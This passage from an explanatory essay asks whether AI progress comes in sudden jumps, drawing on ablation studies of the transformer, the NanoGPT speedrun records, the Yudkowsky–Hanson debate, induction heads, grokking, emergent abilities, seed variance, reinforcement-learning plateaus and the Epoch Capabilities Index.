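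In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared hundreds of published models and estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They credited the transformer with a roughly 60-fold gain, which is 41% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is uncertain, and Parker Whitfill has argued that it may be about ten times too high because better methods and larger compute budgets tend to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

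### Removing inventions one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the sources of this gain. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

| Modern component | Gain in efficiency |
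|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent word order | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a different formula inside each unit | 1.17-fold |
| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05-fold |

These are modest gains, and they overlap. When the team reversed four of the changes together, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. (Another way of comparing the same runs gives 2.7-fold.) Gundlach and his colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than it did in a Model T, so testing old parts one at a time would overstate how much each new part contributes.

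The team then compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can compare words with each other directly. At the smallest scale, a modern transformer with all its improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even allowing generously for improvements the team could not test, the total gain stayed under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

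The advantage grew with model size, and this growth seems to account for most of the missing gain. Gundlach and his colleagues extended their measurements to the compute budgets of 2023 and found a total gain of 3,360-fold.

| Source | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
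| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

By this estimate, the transformer was a very large single contribution. They conclude that progress has been "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". The 72% figure depends on what counts as one invention, though. Their LSTM is a plain version that researchers could have built in 2012, and the comparison attributes every difference between the two designs to the transformer. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to compare words, was already improving machine translation before 2017. The transformer's inventors made it the centre of the design and dropped word-by-word reading. A finer count would split the 72% into several smaller contributions, some of them earlier than the transformer.

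### How a small gain becomes a large one

Improvements to ordinary algorithms often bring larger gains on larger problems. A simple way to sort a list compares every item with every other, which takes about a million comparisons for 1,000 items. A better method needs about 10,000, a hundredfold gain. For a million items, the gain is about 50,000-fold. Improvement is also very uneven across algorithms. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson found that about half of the algorithm families they surveyed across computer science had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously.

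The transformer's advantage grows in a similar way. No model can predict text perfectly, so Gundlach and his colleagues subtracted the error that would remain for any model and looked at the avoidable part. They fitted it with the formula

avoidable error = A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, A is a constant and α describes how quickly the error falls. The value of α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks slight, but it means that halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. Every halving therefore widens the transformer's advantage about 18-fold. In the experiments, the advantage went from 7.9-fold to 29-fold when the avoidable error fell by only about a quarter.

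At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the fitted curves give an advantage of about 77-fold. The compute behind notable models has since grown about fourfold a year, which makes the advantage grow by about 63% a year. After six years it would be about 1,400-fold, even if nobody had improved the transformer at all. (The 352-fold gain in the table is lower because the better balance between size and data gets separate credit.)

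The balance between model size and amount of training text is an even clearer case of a delayed effect. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any additional compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow equally, about tenfold each in this case. Their approach is known as Chinchilla scaling.

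Gundlach and his colleagues derive a formula for the efficiency gained by switching from Kaplan's rule to the newer one. The gain is less than 1% at 10^19 calculations, 1.2-fold at 10^20, and 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023. Nobody could have noticed the problem from small experiments alone, and later researchers blame the original mistake partly on the small size of the models that Kaplan's team used. The field's actual gain depends on how many developers had followed the old rule, which is unclear.

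So an invention can have its effect years after it is made. A method might even do worse than its rivals in every affordable test and overtake them only at a scale nobody has tried, like the new design in an earlier example that started below the old one but improved faster. On a graph, such a basic mechanism would look more like a trend break than a discontinuity, because most of its effect comes as budgets grow.

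The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of the same design shows algorithmic progress of 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but none when measured against other transformers. A forecaster who sees the 63% figure might expect a steady supply of new ideas, even though developers are only using more compute with an old one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that trying to limit algorithmic progress without limiting compute would probably not work.

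### How far to trust the 72%

The experiments used far less computation than the largest models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 calculations, so conclusions about the largest models extend the fitted lines across about five more powers of ten. Small errors in a slope produce large errors over that range. When Gundlach and his colleagues varied the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the better balance still supplied most of the gain in every version, so their large combined share is more certain than the size of the total.

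The LSTM may also deserve a better slope. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs.

The 3,360-fold total also leaves out training data, which is a larger omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models from combinations of seven published recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, the newest text brought a 12-fold gain on a set of fairly easy tests, and the newest recipe brought a 3.7-fold gain. As with the model components, the two gains overlap, so together they brought about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

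All seven recipes were already transformers, so this result is consistent with the transformer's importance. After the large step of 2017, much of the progress seems to have come from gradually better ways to collect and filter text. Adding a 12-fold gain from data to Gundlach's total would lower the transformer's share from 72% to about 55%. That figure is rough because the two teams used different tests at different scales, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones. They also argue that measuring efficiency understates what better recipes did, because many of the changes made it possible to train large models without the process breaking down.

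Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, thinks both data and growing scale matter, and notes that AI has recently improved without much growth in training compute. That improvement is hard to attribute to an old invention that gains value only from more compute. Gundlach's count also stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

### Seventy-seven records in a training contest

For evidence of many small gains, the best record comes from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Participants train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed prediction error on eight Nvidia chips, as fast as they can. Everyone can see and reuse the code behind each record. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, publishes the log. The first 21 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 2.93, a 15-fold gain in eight months. The five largest steps were these:

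| Record | Main change | Minutes | Share of the 15-fold gain (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four updates to the network's design | 22.3 to 15.2 | 14% |
| 2 | Tuned training settings, rotary encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 13% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, faster software for attention | 7.2 to 5.03 | 13% |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers and other changes | 10.8 to 8.2 | 10% |
| 3 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights | 31.4 to 24.9 | 8% |

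The three largest of the 20 steps supplied 40% of the gain, compared with 15% if all steps were equal. But if the steps were random and unrelated, as assumed in the earlier step-size test, the top three would supply about 41% on average. The largest alone would supply 18%, compared with 14% in the log. These records are uneven, but no more than expected by chance. Several of the big steps also combine separate ideas that arrived on the same day.

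The choice of scale matters here as well, because counting minutes would favour earlier records, which started from longer training times. Record 2 saved 13.6 minutes, 32% of all the minutes saved. Record 12 shortened the training by almost the same percentage as Record 2 did, but saved barely two minutes.

A burst of records followed Muon, the closest thing in the contest to a new basic mechanism, but most of the gain came from other work. The record had stood at 31.4 minutes for four months when Muon appeared in October 2024. Within seven weeks, nine more records had brought it down to about 5 minutes. The log lists only two of those nine as work on Muon itself, and these two supplied about a sixth of the gain. Most of the others brought in methods that already existed elsewhere, though Muon may have drawn people to the contest.

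METR (2026) sorted all 77 records up to March 2026, by which time the training took 1.43 minutes. Ideas that its researcher judged shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a setting, account for a factor of roughly 21 in the total 31-fold gain, and novel ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5. The difference is large, though the sorting is one person's judgement, made with an AI assistant's help.

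Progress also slowed. Record 21 counted as 2.997 minutes after organisers changed the timing rules. The next 56 records cut that time by slightly more than half, an average gain of about 1.3% each. The gains came irregularly. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth within three months.

The contest was very unlikely to produce another invention as important as the transformer. It started with a transformer, and the model's target never changes, so a method that helps only at large scale would look minor or fail to set a record. Borrowed ideas also look easier to develop than they were. One participant adopted FlexAttention in a single record, but other people had done the difficult work of writing it.

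Some contest gains may shrink at larger scale, whereas the transformer's advantage grew. Jordan reports that the October 2024 code, which trained the small model more than three times as fast as the baseline, cut the cost of reaching the level of a model 12 times larger by a factor of about 2.5. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose. But developers later used Muon itself in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

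These results are consistent if a few inventions set the direction and many refinements follow. Gundlach's experiments compare two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, across a decade, while the contest records what people did within one of them. Someone who looked only at the contest would conclude that no single invention mattered much, but might overlook the work that made either design useful if they looked only at the comparison.

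### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson have argued about how much a single striking invention should count. In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used no human games, had a simpler design than earlier versions of AlphaGo, and reached a superhuman level after three days.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected knowledge gathered over generations, and components from many companies, to matter more than architecture. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it, and one laboratory built it from a few general parts. Go programs had also gone from being nowhere near beating a professional to being far above human level in about two years, without any AI improving itself.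 Yudkowsky admitted he had lost money betting against such speed. He also granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI.

Hanson answered with his earthquake comparison. One big advance should only slightly change an estimate of how lumpy AI progress is. Suppose a field of ordinary lumpiness produces an advance this large once every ten years on average, and an unusually lumpy field once every three. The chance of at least one in ten years is then 63% in the ordinary field and 96% in the lumpy one. Someone who thought AI equally likely to be either kind and then saw at least one such advance in ten years should raise the chance that it is unusually lumpy from 50% to only 60%. Seeing two or more would raise it to 76%.

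In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson conceded that AlphaGo was a lump and didn't fit a picture in which all teams progress equally at all times. But he thought it was consistent with the lumpiness of computing over the previous 70 years, when impressive demonstrations had repeatedly convinced people that AI was close. He added that big ideas usually need many small insights to go with them before they work, which smooths the overall pace.

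His argument about frequency is sound, but Yudkowsky was also making a claim about what is possible. One example is enough to show that a simple, general method can replace a large body of human knowledge in a difficult field, though not how many other fields are like Go. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple transformer with a great deal of compute beat many specialised programs. This strengthens the case for simple methods considerably, but it is weaker evidence of a jump because so much of the improvement came from larger budgets.

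### Counting citations

Hanson also proposed a test that doesn't rely on famous examples. If a field advances through a few huge discoveries, its citations should be concentrated on a few papers. An earlier study had found that most fields have nearly the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning depends unusually heavily on huge discoveries, its recent papers should depart from that distribution, but Hanson expected them to fit it.

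He soon noted that citations might follow a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. The best paper might be ten times as important as the second best in one field and only slightly more important in another. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper twice as often as the second, the citation curves will be identical. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness before accepting it. He also suggested looking at the value of patents, which might measure the size of an advance more directly.

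The weakness is more serious than he allowed. If nearly every field has the same citation curve, we can't tell from the curve alone whether the fields are equally lumpy or citations don't reflect the difference. A fair test would first have to show that citations are more concentrated in some field that other evidence shows to be lumpy.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the test for machine learning. In the 2019 interview, Hanson relied on the general finding that citation patterns do not vary by field and did not cite a new count of AI papers. He allowed that lumpiness might still vary "in some more fundamental sense" that citations do not capture.

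## Sudden and gradual learning in training experiments

The training contest and the comparisons of designs measured finished models. Jumps can also occur within a single training run. These are easier to study because researchers can save copies of the network along the way, examine its parts and rerun the training with one thing changed, much as Lenski's team did with frozen bacteria.

### A circuit for copying

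The best-known example comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two heads in different layers can form a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again:

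1. A previous-token head, in an early layer, has already added to each token a record of the token before it. The earlier "Dursley" therefore carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, compares the current "Mrs" with these records and picks out "Dursley".
3. The induction head then raises the probability that the model gives to "Dursley" as the next token.

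The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence that appears nowhere in the training text. But when "Mrs Potter" first appeared in the story, models with the circuit did worse than before it formed, because they predicted "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Loss is −ln(p), measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The difference was under 0.15 nats until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. The probability given to the correct token was then typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, up from at most 1.16 times. While this difference was growing, induction heads formed and the overall loss, which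 normally falls more and more slowly, briefly fell faster.

For small models, there is strong evidence that the circuit caused the improvement. One-layer models can't form it and never improved much in this way. When the team changed the design so that a single head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all the benefit of a longer text. For the largest models, the team had only about 15 saved copies per run and did not remove any heads. In those models, some broader change, such as layers starting to work together, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

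### Whether half a circuit is useful

An induction head has nothing to compare without the previous-token records, and those records don't help with copying until an induction head uses them. This looks like a fitness valley, because training, like natural selection, doesn't favor a part for what it could do later.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small transformers on artificial languages to test when the first half of the circuit, the previous-token head, forms. None formed in ten runs on a language without repeated passages, where copying was useless. In another language, the previous token helped predict the next one even without copying, and previous-token heads formed in all ten runs in which Howe prevented the full circuit from developing. Like feathers, this part of the circuit appeared without its later function when it had another use.

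When a language does contain repetition, though, previous-token heads form before the copying ability, even if they have no separate use. This is probably because training adjusts all the weights slightly at once, and neither half of the circuit starts at exactly zero. Suppose the benefit is the product of the two halves' strengths, and each half grows at a rate proportional to the other. If both start at 1% of full strength, the circuit gives 1% of its full benefit halfway through the process and 10% three quarters of the way through, so the other 90% arrives in the last quarter. Every adjustment lowers the loss a little, but the improvement still looks like a jump.

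Real language models show the same sequence. Howe examined Pythia, a family of public models saved at many points in training. After about 1 billion tokens, previous-token heads were clearly present, but repeating a random sequence improved the model's predictions by only about 0.02 nats. In the next saved copy, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the improvement was 9.7 nats, which corresponds to a 16,000-fold higher probability for the right token. Someone who tested only for copying would have missed the previous-token heads already present in the earlier copy.

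How long an induction head takes to emerge also depends on the task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that, in a simplified setting, this time grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

### Grokking

Some networks memorise their training examples and learn the general rule only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues named this "grokking" in *Grokking* (2022). They used problems from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. In the main example, they trained a small transformer on half of all the division problems for a "clock" with 97 numbers and tested it on the other half. It solved the training problems almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. For the first 100,000 steps, its answers to the test problems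 showed very little sign that it had learned the rule, and they were nearly perfect only after close to a million steps.

The long wait is more surprising than the speed of the rise. By these figures, the rise could have taken up to 900,000 steps, nine times as long as the wait. It looks abrupt partly because the graph shows time on a logarithmic scale.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens inside a network during such a wait. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which 113 is subtracted from any total that reaches it. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and worked out the network's method from its weights. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and picks the answer whose angle matches the total. For example, if each unit is 1/113 of a full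 turn, 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3. Together they make 477.9 degrees, or 117.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 37, the correct answer (150 − 113). The network does this with five different sizes of unit at once, which makes the right answer stand out.

Once the team knew the method, they could measure it separately from memorisation. They filtered the network's outputs either to keep only the part that came from the angle method or to remove only that part, and calculated the loss in each case.

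| Passes through the training data | What the network was doing | Loss on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorising the training problems | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Gradually replacing memorised answers with the angle method | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Shedding what was left of the memorised answers | Falls suddenly |

The angle method developed for 8,000 passes without any visible improvement on new problems. Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights, made this possible. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger weights than the angle method does, so each improvement in the method let the network solve the same training problems with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks never grokked.

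The intermediate stages were therefore useful, as Darwin's argument about organs requires, but they did not improve results on the measure an observer would naturally watch. This supports Christiano's general claim about human evolution, that a process can improve smoothly at what it selects for while its results on other measures change abruptly.

But the smooth measures would not have warned anyone of the jump, because they rely on the five unit sizes that the finished network uses, which nobody knew in advance. Nanda and his colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will come. Grokking also depends on the set-up. Power's team found that the gap between training and test results mostly disappeared with larger training sets. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic.

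### Abilities that appear in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the debate about jumps between models, rather than within a training run. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion, so the threshold for the same ability can differ between model families.

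One of their cases is a reason not to assume that a missing ability needs a new mechanism. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design or its training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, later beat chance at 540 billion weights. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion weights, so a gradual rise between the two sizes would have looked the same as a jump.

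Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how the models are scored. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI explains that a test that accepts only exact answers gives a sum with one wrong digit the same score as a wildly wrong one. Nobody had reported emergent abilities in large vision models, but Schaeffer produced one by scoring a vision model just as harshly.

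Extending the earlier ten-step example to more levels of accuracy shows how this works, if errors at different steps are independent:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A score with partial credit would rise steadily from 50 to 99. The exact-answer score barely moves at first, then rises by 55 points while per-step accuracy rises by 9 points.

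One reply is that many real tasks do require every step to be right. A program with one faulty line may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit may go to a stranger, so the change from 35% to 90% matters to the person using the system. Schaeffer's objection still applies to prediction, because somebody who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted the change, just as somebody who knew rocket speeds could have predicted the record for crossing the Atlantic.

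Scoring also doesn't explain every case of sudden improvement. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six of their tasks improved in models whose scores were still near chance. But they point out that a lack of partial credit can't explain why accuracy on the intermediate steps of a problem rises above chance, and that some emergent abilities appear on multiple-choice tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, on two multiple-choice exams, the probability models gave to the correct answer started to improve only after their general loss on text had fallen below a certain level. This is good evidence of a threshold where the trend changes, but not necessarily of a discontinuity.

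### A smooth curve made of abrupt steps

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, even when particular abilities appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that both patterns have the same cause. In their model, a network learns a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, and at any moment it either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful far more often than others, according to a power law:

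frequency of skill k = c / k^(1 + α)

Here k is the skill's place in the list, α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and c makes them add up to 1. The network first learns the skills that are useful most often.

Suppose α is 1. The second skill is then useful a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. If the network needs the same number of examples to learn each skill, skill k takes k² times as much data as the first.

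| Skills learned | Data needed (first skill = 1) | Avoidable error left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 16 | 13% |
| 16 | 256 | 3.7% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.9% |

After the first few skills, each 16-fold increase in data cuts the error to roughly a quarter of its previous value, so a graph of error against data is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Learning skill 65 removes only about 1.5% of the remaining error, too little to notice on most graphs, but the network goes from failure to success on the tasks that need that skill.

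The first skill supplies 61% of all the progress in this example, so it is a large lump. The overall pattern resembles Hanson's view that a few insights have wide scope and a great many have narrow scope. It also fits the induction circuit, which is useful in so much text that its formation is visible on the loss curve. Olsson's team notes that the effect of learning arithmetic, by contrast, would be microscopic on that curve.

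Michaud's team tested the explanation on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask asked whether three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. The explanation therefore works when the data have this structure.

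It is less clear that ordinary language breaks down into discrete skills. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of some tokens improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved across several sizes. To fit the theory, each prediction that improved gradually would have to depend on many skills. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with longer training.

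If the theory is right, forecasters could predict when a skill will appear by estimating how often it helps predict the training text. That might be feasible for knowing the names of rare animals, but it would be hard for a skill like long-term planning, because nobody knows how to count the places in a text where it helps.

### Luck between training runs

Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in random order. A number called a seed determines both, so researchers can repeat a run exactly or change only the seed to see how much the results vary by chance. Most studies of emergent abilities used one run per model size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of chance.

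Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. In one task, the models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing almost completely. The same two groups appeared with a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring did not cause the split.

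As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A gradual rise like this can look like a jump on a graph. For example, if the chance of success at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a laboratory trains one model of each size, there is a 57% chance that its results will show a single change from failure to success. Another laboratory could see the change at a different size, or see success at one size and failure at the next. Neither could tell from its own results that the underlying chance had risen smoothly.

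Zhao's team found one abrupt change that luck can't explain. In the addition task, no model below a minimum size succeeded. With three layers, or two heads in each layer, some seeds succeeded, and the successes were already clearly separate from the failures. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the size at which a typical model's performance jumps is a poor guide to the smallest model that could learn the task.

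The researchers also tested language models from the Qwen2.5 family. Training many of these from scratch would have been too expensive, so they reset the last part of each network to random weights 80 times and continued training from each reset. When 10% of the new training data came from a multiple-choice exam, the models with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, while those with 1.5 billion consistently reached at least about chance level. Much of this difference came from whether the models could answer in the required format. The experiment is modest evidence about large models, because they have far more chances to differ than resetting only the last part allows.

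### Forecasting a jump

Zhao's results show how the chance of learning something can change with model size, while Howe tried to predict when an ability will appear from signs inside a single run. Thirty transformers with identical settings but different seeds learned to copy repeated text after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. In each run, Howe noted when the previous-token head passed a fixed strength. Runs in which this happened earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean exactly the same order). This signal gave a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on the overall loss ordered the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected jumps that were already under way.

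Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on 20 new runs, with changes to the model's width and the language. In 19 of them, the ability appeared within the predicted 300-step interval. But the 975-step delay depended on the training settings, and halving the size of the weight adjustments more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule worked better, because the head formed about 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appeared. If the head forms at step 5,000, copying should appear at about step 5,950. This rule predicted all five runs of a further test correctly.

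The original rule also gave false alarms. In the language where previous-token heads had a separate use, it predicted copying in all ten runs where copying could not develop. Knowing one part of the mechanism was not enough to predict copying, because that part could serve another purpose. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring a small amount of actual copying.

These results are encouraging but narrow. They come from a single-author preprint by Howe, who used very small language models for the main tests and already knew which part to look for. In Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, an alarm that did not rely on such knowledge looked excellent at first but then failed its confirmation test. Howe also found that the weak copying before the jump was almost unrelated to when the jump came. This weakens the hope, raised by the worm larva's two-pixel eye, that testing for weak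 versions of an ability will give useful warning. Such tests may show that the ability is possible without showing how soon it will become strong.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. This method suits mathematics and programming because computers can check the answers, and it is now very important in developing frontier models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

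Several runs of this kind show a long plateau in performance followed by a steep rise. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes this pattern in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that learned to solve artificial programming puzzles. The same model showed the pattern when it wrote simulations of bouncing balls, as did a 14-billion-weight model from another family trained on different puzzles. In the first of these runs, performance collapsed with further training.

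All-or-nothing rewards can produce such a plateau. In the ten-step problem, a model with 50% accuracy per step receives a reward about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has very little to learn from. At 70%, it receives one about once in 35 attempts. Each improvement makes rewards more frequent, which speeds up the next improvement. The strict score therefore affects how quickly the model learns, as well as hiding gradual progress from an observer. Rewarding partial success could change the course of training.

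Easier tasks can shorten the wait, much as the simpler operations that earned energy did in Avida. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical theory of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks of mixed length. The model solves the short tasks first, then spends a long time with almost no reward on the next length before it improves rapidly. Meanwhile, training on the short tasks continues to strengthen skills that the longer ones need, even after visible progress on the short ones has stopped.

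### From small models to frontier systems

Small experiments can show that a mechanism for jumps exists and how it works. Researchers can remove an induction head, repeat a run with hundreds of seeds or create a language in which half a circuit is useless. Nobody can do this on the same scale with frontier models, because one training run can be enormously expensive. General findings are the most likely to carry over to those models, for example that an ability can appear suddenly even though the parts behind it grew gradually.

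Sizes and dates carry over much less well to frontier models. Most of these experiments test one skill in isolation, while a frontier model learns many at once, and some of those may compete with or depend on each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that trends fitted to smaller models offer limited insight into larger ones. Small experiments also can't show what share of a frontier model's abilities arrive in jumps, because researchers often chose the tasks for their sudden changes.

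The public may also never see a jump that happens during training. In large models, the induction circuit forms in perhaps the first 1% or 2% of training, so every finished large model should already have it. The public would see the jump only if one released model had stopped training just before it and the next had continued past it. Abilities that appear near the end of the largest training runs are more likely to differ between one release and the next.

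## The record of released AI systems

Outsiders can't watch a frontier model during training, but they can test it after its release. The results now cover several years and well over a hundred models, which is enough to apply the tests for jumps to AI itself.

### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark covers the whole period since GPT-4. Most older ones have become too easy, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on many newer ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore links benchmarks through the models tested on them. If one model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its scores roughly show how much harder the new one is. A model tested only on the old benchmark can then be compared with one tested only on the new one. Epoch AI does this for all the models and benchmarks in its data at once, using the S-shaped formula from the discussion of test scores,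 to estimate one ability value for each model.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Old scores also change a little whenever new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 in the mid-2026 table, but Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7 in the September 2026 edition. The 90% interval for each score is about 6 points wide, so these scores are too close to show which model is better.

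### Seventeen steps since GPT-4

In the September edition, the record rises in 17 steps from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This counts o1-preview and o1-mini as one step because OpenAI released them on the same day.

| New record | Date | Points gained | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, with o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.6 | 18% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 | 17% |
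| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 | 7% |
| The other 12 records | | 15.2 | 42% |

The two o1 steps account for 35% of the gain, three times what they would if all 17 steps were equal. But in the earlier model of random steps, the two largest of 17 would also account for about 35% on average. The sizes alone are therefore not evidence that AI progress is unusually lumpy.

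The two largest steps were the first two to use a new training method. If the steps had come in random order, the chance of that would be 1 in 136. That figure overstates the evidence, because people singled out the method after seeing its results. The o1 steps are also not the largest on record. In an older edition from Epoch AI, which goes back to December 2021, GPT-3.5 beat the previous record by 8.7 points and GPT-4 then beat GPT-3.5 by 7.2. Those early scores are very uncertain, and the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122.

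### How early o1 came

The size of the discontinuity depends heavily on which earlier trend the tester extends to December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Prediction for December 2024 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.0 | 131.5 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI's line for record-setting models without reasoning | 6.4 | 134.3 | 1.3 |
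| Google's GLaM (December 2021) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.3 | 134.1 | 1.0 |

For the top row, the record rose 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 a year. Another half year at that rate adds 1.5 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, and (142.7 − 131.5) / 3.0 is 3.7 years. (The bottom row uses the older edition, where o1 has 142.3.)

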